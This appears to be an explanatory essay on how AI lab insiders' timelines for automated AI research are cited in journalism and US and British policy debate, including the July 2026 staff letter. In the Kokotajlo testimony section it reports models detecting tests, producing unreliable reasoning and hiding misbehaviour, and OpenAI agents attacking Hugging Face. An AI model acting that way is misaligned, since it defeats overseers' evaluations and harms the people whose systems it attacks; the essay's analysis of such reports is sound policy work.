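# Citing AI lab insiders' timelines in policy and public argument

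## What does it mean to cite a lab insider's timeline?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. The timelines that attract the most attention come from people at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Some of these people expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years. Each improved system could then help build the next, and progress might speed up sharply. This feedback loop is why many leading researchers believe AI will change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Outsiders can rarely judge such forecasts, so journalists, legislators and campaigners often cite who believes them as a reason to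 believe them too.

On September 19, 2026, Newsday ran an Associated Press story headlined "Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously ..." The scenario is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models find ways to improve themselves and build their successors.

The body of the story supports the headline less than a reader might expect. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. It had not said how close Claude was to full autonomy. OpenAI had a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Only Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, had given dates for full automation, which he expected by 2027 at the latest and possibly by the end of 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's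 AI division, had described a different aim, advanced AI that stays within limits. A subheading halfway down the page uses "some AI labs" instead of "leading labs".

The headline is loosely true, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all described their work as heading towards automation. But it could lead readers to think that all three had forecast an early date, when only one had.

### Insiders and their milestone

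The word "insider" covers any current or former employee or executive of a frontier lab, and these people have very different jobs. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so readers tend to take what he writes, even in his personal newsletter, as reflecting the company's views. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, works on making models more capable. Evan Hubinger leads a safety team at Anthropic that studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and now runs a small research nonprofit. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he resigned partly so that he could speak more freely. A former employee has more freedom to talk but no longer sees the newest models. A safety researcher may know a lot about how models misbehave but little about the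 supply of chips.

Many citations blur these differences, or blur insiders with everyone else who studies AI. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and others from universities such as Princeton and Stanford. A count across all 25 describes leading AI researchers as a whole, so a claim about lab staff requires separating the two groups. It is just as easy to attribute an employee's view to the company. Anthropic publishes remarks by its employees with a note that they are individual views and not official positions, but a hurried writer can still report them as what "Anthropic believes".

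The milestone needs the same care. Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of developing better AI systems, with little human labour, but speakers set very different thresholds for it. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI progress as automation, which the labs have already achieved. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* sets the milestone at a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

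### How to read a timeline

The most informative timelines assign probabilities to a range of dates. In May 2026, Clark (2026) gave a roughly 60% chance in *Import AI 455* that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027. Together, these figures imply about a 30% chance that it happens by the end of 2027, another 30% that it happens in 2028, and 40% that it happens later or never.

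Forecasters often summarize all this with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Clark's median falls in 2028, around the end of August if his probability for that year is spread evenly. A forecaster who thinks the event may never happen has no average date, but still has a median as long as "never" gets less than half the probability. This matters for Clark, whose remaining 40% is not a prediction of 2029. He wrote that if automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix, and that could take a long time.

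Kokotajlo guessed about 50% by the end of 2028, so his median is the end of that year. He also told the senators that he and his team think automation "could happen any year now". The two remarks are consistent, but the first is a much stronger claim. Saying that something could happen by 2028 commits the speaker to very little, perhaps only to a probability high enough to be worth mentioning. Clark at 60%, Kokotajlo at 50% and a sceptic at 5% could all agree with it. Only Clark could also say that it will probably happen by 2028, because that requires a probability above one half and Kokotajlo's estimate falls just short.

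"As soon as" has the same weakness, because it gives only the earliest part of a forecast. John Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), an article on the government technology site Nextgov, ran under a headline that attributed to experts the view that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". In May 2026 a headline writer could truthfully have used the same words for Clark's view of self-building AI, although he thought there was about a 70% chance that it would not arrive by the end of the next year. Accurate reporting doesn't take much more room. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave Clark's milestone, probability and date in one sentence.

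*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes a comparison that shows how much the milestone matters. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Even for the same milestone, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

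### Five kinds of statement

People who cite the labs use several kinds of statements in the same role: forecasts, company targets, claims that something is possible, reports of how much AI already speeds up the work, and warnings of harm.

A target is a date by which a company aims to achieve something, such as OpenAI's date of March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intended system as working under human supervision, a lower bar than Clark's. The Information reported the same date as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is easy to mistake a target for a prediction, since executives often announce a goal by saying what they expect to have. But a manager can sensibly set a date that the team has a one-in-three chance of meeting, because a tight deadline concentrates effort, while a forecaster who called that date likely would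 be misstating the odds. Targets do carry some information, since companies put staff and money behind them. Clark listed several labs' and start-ups' goals in making his own case, but concluded from them only that one should expect at least some progress.

Anthropic's June essay presents recursive self-improvement as a possibility. The company wrote that it is "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and the essay's chronology of AI development dates it "20XX?". Of the three futures Anthropic described, it judged that the evidence pointed to the middle one, in which AI does much of the development work while humans still set the direction and judge the results. It also called full self-improvement plausible. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) kept the "could" in its headline, but its closing lines described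 AI that builds itself as "on the horizon".

Clark co-wrote that essay a month after publishing his 60% forecast. The forecast is personal, while the essay is a company document that gives no number, so it would be a mistake to attribute the 60% to Anthropic. The statement that lab employees signed in July 2026, which Clark reprinted, also describes only a possibility: the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

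Labs can back reports of present speed-up with internal data. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. At OpenAI, by mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, though OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures.

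None of these figures includes a date for full automation. To get one, a reader has to add an assumption about the work people still do, above all choosing which problems to pursue. Anthropic said it was "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give AI that ability. Readers who think they can will take the eightfold figure as a sign that full automation is close, while those who think they can't will take it as evidence that programming tools have improved.

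Warnings of harm are the easiest statements to mistake for timelines because they often include a number and a time period. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote in a post quoted by Turing Post that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. The quoted words claim a possibility on behalf of an unspecified "we", while the percentage is his alone. Both concern human extinction, and neither gives a date for automated research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him under a headline about labs, though he was speaking for himself.

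The verb "fear" can combine a warning with a forecast. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, a TIME article, Booth (2026) considers whether to believe the people building AI, who, according to the summary line under the title, "fear progress will soon accelerate violently". People fear things they think likely, but they also fear unlikely things that would be terrible, so the verb alone doesn't show how likely the people building AI think this acceleration is.

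### The appeal as an argument

Written out in full, the appeal to insiders has six steps:

1. Insiders say X, for instance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028.
2. They mostly agree about X.
3. They are well placed to know.
4. They are sincere and unbiased.
5. So X is likely.
6. So policy should act now.

Few people spell out all six. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, covered several of them in a few lines. He wrote that he believed AI systems would get much better, and "so do other people at other frontier labs", which had spent tens of billions of dollars that year based on this prediction. A reader who comes to think X likely because insiders think so, without judging their reasons, is deferring to them. Deference is often sensible, as when a patient trusts a doctor. Here it depends on several separate claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

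The quotation may misstate what insiders said. If they set a target or said only that automation was possible, they never said it was likely, and their expertise can't make up for the missing probability estimate.

Saying that most members of a group share a view is a further claim, one of consensus, and quotations from three or four people show only that some members hold it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

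Insiders may also make forecasts without relying on private information. Clark wrote that he based his 60% estimate mainly on public information: scientific papers, benchmark results and companies' released products. His experience may make him a better judge of that material, but outsiders can inspect it too, so his forecast is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than readers might assume from his job title.

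An insider can sincerely believe a timeline and still be biased, perhaps by years spent among colleagues who share the same hopes. Evidence of sincerity is therefore not evidence that the timeline is unbiased. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June warning while preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show that Clark or his co-author wrote anything they didn't believe.

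Even if all of that holds, honest, well-informed people who agree with one another can still be wrong about dates, particularly for an event with no precedent, so X is only as likely as their track record and reasons make it.

The final step, to policy, is unusual because it can hold even if the step before it fails. The experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research was, but the workshop report still concluded that the possibility "warrants preparatory action now". Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to military planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. Politicians already reason this way. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree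 that humans must always retain control. For his proposal to make sense, the danger has to be possible and serious, but automation doesn't have to be more likely than not.

A likely X also doesn't settle what to do, since two officials who accept the same forecast may weigh its risks and benefits differently. Much depends on how much harm the measure would do if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Kokotajlo asked the Senate for far more transparency from AI companies, which a senator who put automation by 2028 at only 10% could still support. He also asked it to redirect computing power away from AI research and development, reducing that work's share to perhaps 10%. By recent estimates, it takes about half of the computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic. The shift would slow the companies' main work whether or not automation was close, so a senator would want much better grounds for believing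 the forecast, or the danger, before voting for it.

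## How have journalists, officials and campaigners cited people at the labs?

In March 2025 Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at The New York Times, published *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Buchanan defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Klein said in his introduction that person after person from AI labs and government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive, and that they expected it within two to three years. He told anyone who still assumed it wasn't coming, "I really think you need to question that." Klein did not name the people from the labs, and Buchanan, who spoke on the record, came from government.

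Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, replied within days in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He objected that Klein had barely explained why he was convinced, offering little beyond one good experience with Deep Research, an AI research tool, and the word of people in industry and government. Readers can learn from this what those people believe, but need their reasons to judge whether they are right. Marcus also doubted that officials' views were independent of the industry's. He argued that AI companies need investors to think AGI is close, and that they have persuaded many officials who lack technical training. If so, officials who repeat the forecast add little evidence for it.

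Marcus saw almost no chance of AGI within three years, and he gave reasons readers could check. Models still made up facts and failed at multiplying twenty-digit numbers, and he had listed the same underlying weaknesses in a 2001 book. This evidence is about the models of early 2025 and has aged, but his complaint about Klein's argument doesn't depend on it. He too pointed to how many people agreed with him, writing that "a great many academics" shared his view that language models are the wrong path to AGI.

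The date mattered because Klein and Buchanan went on to discuss policy. Klein was frustrated that people who expected such a large change had so few proposals beyond controls on chip exports. Buchanan replied that you can "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that AGI is coming soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027. Marcus objected that export controls and huge investments in infrastructure rest almost entirely on the assumptions that AGI is near and that language models will lead to it. He wanted the country to hedge by funding other lines of research.

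Kevin Roose, another Times columnist, argued that same month that AGI was near, in a column the Oman Observer reprinted. He stated his conclusions in the first person, including "I believe that the right time to start preparing for AGI is now". Readers can later hold Roose accountable for his forecast, but not Klein's anonymous contacts for theirs.

### Calls for regulation

More people cited insiders in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senator Bernie Sanders responded within a day that "the very people building this technology admit that it could threaten the future of ..." according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. JB Branch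 of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also cited "the people building the most powerful AI systems in the world" and asked why Congress wasn't listening.

Sanders' use of "admit" makes the claim more persuasive by presenting a belief as a fact that someone has finally revealed. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* has the same problem in a stronger form, reporting that a former researcher, Coxon, "admitted" that the top companies "are aware" of the danger. Coxon had described what people believe, whereas "aware" implies that the danger is real. He also wasn't speaking for the companies.

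Other journalists were vague about who held such views. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, attributed the view that humans could go extinct within the decade to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", a far larger group than the "some researchers" of the headline. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning from "AI pioneers". The title in the browser tab added "executives", and the summary referred to "some of AI's top minds". These groups are different, since a pioneer of the field may have left industry years ago and an executive may never have done research.

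In October, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, made the most explicit argument that insiders' alarm justifies government action. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she wrote that the engineers, researchers and executives who understand AI best were "the ones sounding the loudest alarms". She argued that industries rarely lobby for their own regulation or warn that their products could cause catastrophe, so when one does, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over". She named no engineer or researcher and gave no date or probability.

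She treated the warnings as statements against interest, which are harder to explain by self-interest than boasts. That is a better reason to believe them than job titles alone, though it depends on regulation actually hurting the companies that ask for it. She mainly proposed a commission that would report within six months on questions such as what powers government needs and who should be liable for what. She also wanted some immediate steps, including independent reviewers inside the companies.

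A month later, the Center for American Progress, the think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, proposed a different body. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (November 2026) recommends a special committee with members from both the House and the Senate. Its summary describes the potential threat from automated AI research as "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". Calling the threat time-sensitive implies a timeline, since the ordinary committees could deal with a danger thirty years away. But like the CSET workshop's call for preparation, the argument depends on only a fair chance of early automation.

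Kokotajlo used insiders more carefully when he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley on September 30, 2026. He gave even odds of automation by the end of 2028 and presented this as a personal guess. Six weeks later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post he co-wrote, moved the date to 2027. He quoted Dan Selsam of OpenAI by name, but mainly on things Selsam could see for himself. Selsam had written that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Those remarks support Kokotajlo's claim that people are losing sight of what their systems do. They may also show how far automation has gone, but Kokotajlo didn't use them to defend his date.

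He also quoted Selsam's prediction that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", and gave three reasons for expecting this. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Their written reasoning, which researchers have used to follow their thinking, is becoming less reliable. And they are becoming good enough at hacking to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Kokotajlo's main example was an attack that summer by about a thousand OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had earlier scored reasonably well on alignment tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, got six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate and could look into only one of several incidents. Senators could ask OpenAI and METR about all of this. They could also check, as Kokotajlo proposed, whether progress towards automation slows at companies whose executives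 say they want to slow down.

The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 statement that more than 1,300 lab employees signed. The signers asked for an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. The bill is more modest and would have a federal standards agency track how far AI systems are improving AI. Pat Harrigan, who is leading the bill with Whitesides, wants to do this "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". A legislator who thinks the signers have the timing wrong could still vote for it, since the measurements would help show who is right.

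### China and public spending

Short timelines also appear in arguments for moving faster. The House Select Committee on the CCP subtitled *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, its June 2025 hearing on competition with China, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Some members drew other conclusions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, who wanted no AI released, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, cited a witness's testimony that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz praised Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, for asking how automated research could lead to strategic surprise, but found the hearing too preoccupied with beating China.

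In September 2025 the opening speaker at the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) combined an argument about the AI race with an anonymous forecast. The speaker said that the United States would shape the standards if it led in AI, that its adversaries would do so if it failed, and that "some experts warn we are just a few years away" from the next stage of the technology. Other advocates of competition hardly need a forecast. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testified to the Senate in favour of export controls to preserve America's technological, economic and military advantages, which a senator could value under almost any timeline.

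People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about policy. Those who mainly fear losing control of it have a reason to slow down, while those who mainly fear a Chinese lead have a reason to hurry. This may be why campaigners for regulation tend to quote insiders' fears, while advocates of a race need only cite "some experts" and a number of years.

People who argue for public spending on AI often cite the race to develop it. According to The Washington Times (2024), an advisory panel proposed in November 2024 that Congress fund an effort to reach AGI, on the model of the Manhattan Project. AI, cloud computing and data centre companies would compete for multiyear government contracts, and the defense secretary would make the work a national priority. Some of the likely contractors employ the people whose forecasts make such a programme seem urgent.

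Others argue for spending because nobody knows the date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised a RAND strategy paper that advised the United States to keep its options open by spending now on AI safety, tools for verifying international agreements, emergency plans and an overhaul of security agencies. This argument would still hold if lab staff turned out to disagree about timelines, and their disagreement might even strengthen it. In Britain, Burnham's proposal for an international agreement on human control also rests on a possibility, but it calls for diplomacy instead of spending.

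### Declining to defer

Some legislators who heard the September warnings were not persuaded. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, speaking anonymously, about Coxon: "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Like deference, this is a judgement about the messenger, and it involves no more knowledge of AI. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me" and save staff from having to learn the subject. This suggests a willingness to defer to colleagues, though not to Coxon.

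Moran of Texas took a middle position. He had shown in 2025 that he took automated research seriously, but after Coxon's resignation he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Other members used the warnings to argue for different measures, including a special session of Congress and a "kill switch" for humans to shut down any AI system.

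Legislators depend on lab staff partly because they have few technical advisers of their own. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) wanted Congress to rebuild the in-house technology think tank it lost in 1995 under Speaker Newt Gingrich. Such advisers could question lab staff about their reasons and report back to members who lack the time or training to do so.

Some campaigners avoid relying on insiders' dates. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book on the danger of superintelligence, calls for action soon "without claiming special knowledge" of the timing. It notes that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, once gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July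 2025. The example is a reason not to be confident in late dates, but it doesn't show that early ones are right.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic, made a similar case to Fortune (2025). He conceded that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic might be "quite optimistic" about how soon AGI would come, but said governments should still plan for it. He argued that governments would put some time into planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

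### Does talk of imminent AGI close debate?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks such talk does more harm than good. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argued that critics find AGI hard to contest because it has no agreed definition or date, and that its promised benefits are so large that they seem to justify almost any present harm. It gave the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway. It also found this kind of argument in Klein's interview, where he raised the idea that government would have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI.

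Another problem with citing insiders is that it affects who counts as an expert. AI Now argued that talk of AGI turns people with technical skills into authorities on hospitals, schools and workplaces, while nurses, parents and workers are seen only as people affected by AI. Knowing how to train a model is relevant to forecasting when AI research will be automated, but much less relevant to deciding what a hospital should do about it.

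Baird's claim that one debate "should be over" is close to what AI Now had in mind, although she left open how government should act. The events of September 2026 fit the institute's account less well. It had argued that the supposed race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore present harms, and that warnings of extinction reduce debate to speeding up or slowing down. Coxon's warning led members of Congress to propose a wide range of measures. Eric Michael Garcia, a journalist at The Independent, also used the occasion to complain that Congress had held almost no hearings on how AI threatens privacy and employment, so alarm about the future drew some attention to present harms. Congressional leaders still did little. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres.

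AI Now countered the companies' forecasts with a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo likewise contrasted technology leaders' claims with the view of an expert panel, which gave only a 23% chance to a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. These are also reports of belief, but they are more useful than the views of Klein's contacts because readers can find out who answered and what the question was. However, the researchers in the first survey were judging whether current approaches would lead to AGI, not when it might arrive, and a 23% chance of so large a change is not reassuring.

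### Names and checkable reasons

Some appeals to unnamed experts come with evidence. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI addressed to heads of government among others, attributes to "some experts" the view that full automation could come within a few years. It also gives figures, such as Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development led by AI rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Readers can confirm that Anthropic published those numbers, but only someone with access to the company can check whether they are right.

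METR gained some of that access. Lifland and colleagues reported in November that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An outside estimate like this gives the public firmer evidence than employees' word, though it is still an estimate of present speed.

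On November 19 Defense One, a US military news site, ran Croxton's story about superintelligence under the same "as soon as next year" headline, which didn't identify the experts. The line below it made a narrower claim, that AI was speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop". The difference matters because many people with longer timelines expect a delay between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, since AI would still need data from other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted much of METR's work but argued that it concerns only the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought there was a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, yet worried that some people were treating it as the baseline.

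| Appeal | People cited | Named? | What a reader could check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, March 2025 | Lab staff and officials | Buchanan only | Klein's experience with one AI tool | Government needs a bigger plan |
| House Oversight Committee, September 2025 | "Some experts" | No | Nothing in the remark | The US must lead |
| Sanders, September 2026 | "The very people building this technology" | Not in the remark | Coxon's public statement | Pause AI and ban superintelligence |
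| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Himself and Selsam | Yes | Selsam's statement and the Hugging Face attack | More transparency, less computing power for AI research |
| Baird, October 2026 | Engineers, researchers and executives | No | Lab leaders' public calls for regulation | Set up a commission |
| GovAI, 2026 | "Some experts" | No | Figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI | Heads of government should prepare |

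Neither GovAI nor Sanders named the experts they cited, but GovAI gave its readers more of the experts' reasoning to evaluate. Reasons matter more than names for a forecast, while a name is most useful when the claim depends on what one person saw, as with Selsam's account of his working day.

The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examines the claims in the lab employees' July statement. The think tank found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. It concluded that some preparation was justified, partly because a political backlash might otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. It urged Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America, whereas Sanders, who also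 took lab staff's warnings seriously, had proposed a moratorium on them.

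## What did lab staff say in the 2026 letter and resignation, and how was it reported?

Many people who cited lab staff in the second half of 2026 drew on either *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, or a series of posts that Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8. Both are short enough to compare closely with the reports about them.

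### What the signers agreed to

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the "world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they saw a real risk that AI would advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They argued that society might therefore need "the option to buy time", which no company or country could easily create alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

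The sentence about automation commits the signers to very little, because it is only a claim about what companies believe could happen. The letter gives no date or probability and doesn't define "close" or "automating". An employee who expects full automation in 2027 could sign it, and so could one who gives it a 15% chance by 2035 but knows that the company's leaders are more optimistic.

Employees can't normally speak for their employers, but Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. So the signers probably described those two companies' views fairly. In its endorsement, OpenAI was as vague about timing as the letter, and said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

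Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter was deliberately vague, so people could sign without believing it was time for a slowdown or agreeing on how bad the dangers were. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signers had given up too much for this. He objected that they had written that a good future "is not guaranteed" when experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. But he called the passage about automated research "solid" and was heartened that so many people had agreed to it.

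Mowshowitz concluded from the letter that many lab employees "expect automated AI research to accelerate soon" and are terrified. Some signatories clearly do expect this, judging by their comments, but outsiders can't infer it from the signatures alone, because people with different expectations could all agree to the wording he praised.

The number of signers grew quickly, so news reports give different totals. There were 1,134 on the first evening and 1,171 the next day, and Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, reported 1,324 in early August. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the first evening's list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers were a small minority of the companies' staff, and 267 of them were anonymous.

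Many of the signatories were very senior, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A recruiter, an account executive and a labour economist also signed, though their jobs would give them little special insight into when AI will take over research. Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser whom Klein interviewed in 2025, signed as a consultant to Anthropic. Coxon and Hubinger signed too, so the letter and the September posts came partly from the same people.

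### Why they signed

Seventy signers had left public comments by the first evening, and their reasons differed widely. Some wanted AI to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, the first and largest stage of training a model, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

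Others wanted only the option of deliberate pacing. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace was not yet dangerous but that faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it so. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and thought the world might never need it. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis.

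A few signers worried about the remedy nearly as much as the problem. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors continued. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, by contrast, wanted binding regulation immediately, and cited harm to jobs, democratic institutions and the environment as well as safety concerns.

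Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, said that slowing down meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. Counting the more than one thousand signatures as votes for slower AI would include hers, Hadfield's and Moore's.

Some of the comments mention time periods. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, thought superhuman AI likely within three to ten years. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities, plausible within two years. These are forecasts of different events, and none gives a date for automated AI research. Wolfe was reporting what unnamed experts believe rather than making his own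 forecast.

The comments about daily work are better evidence, but only of how far automation has gone. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. He did not extrapolate to a date and said, "I'm not sure if or where it tops out." Alex Cloud, a colleague, had been writing code by hand a year earlier and now gave Claude high-level instructions. Cloud expected the trend to continue, "possibly" until AI development involved almost no human input.

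### How the press reported the letter

Hadas Gold's CNN story ran on local news sites under headlines such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Gold opened by writing that staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development". They had actually asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, as Gold explained in the second paragraph. But the story left out the sentence where the signers gave their reason for asking, which was that companies could be close to automating research.

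The headline wrongly attributed to all the signers what only some of them wanted, but it had some basis. It fits Gao and Clyde, and Gao's comment comes first in the letter's list. Altman had also said that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Several other outlets ran stories that were more accurate than their headlines. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* opened by saying that the staff wanted to be able to slow AI "if necessary". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stated that "it is not a call to stop". The headline of Washenko (2026), *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, would have suited Surraco, but the letter does not ask for rules on what companies may do.

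Fortune published the most careful account. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the signers wanted help building tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Nolan also quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause".

Other reports changed what the signers had said about timing. Axios wrote that "America's AI architects" were converging on a consensus that progress "may soon demand a slowdown". The signers had written "may", but Axios added "soon". The word "consensus" also needs care, because the signatures show agreement across rival companies but not what employees who didn't sign think. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, also used the word, telling Nolan that there was "such strong consensus on this point".

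The Moroccan news site Le360 changed the letter's claim about automation. Its article, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, attributed to the signers the claim that "recent advances suggest" the companies may be approaching automated research. The signers had cited only the companies' belief, not any advances, so a reader of Le360 would think the letter offered evidence for a short timeline rather than testimony.

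### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his departure in seven posts on X. The technology blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts had 169 million views by September 13. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike received when he resigned from OpenAI.

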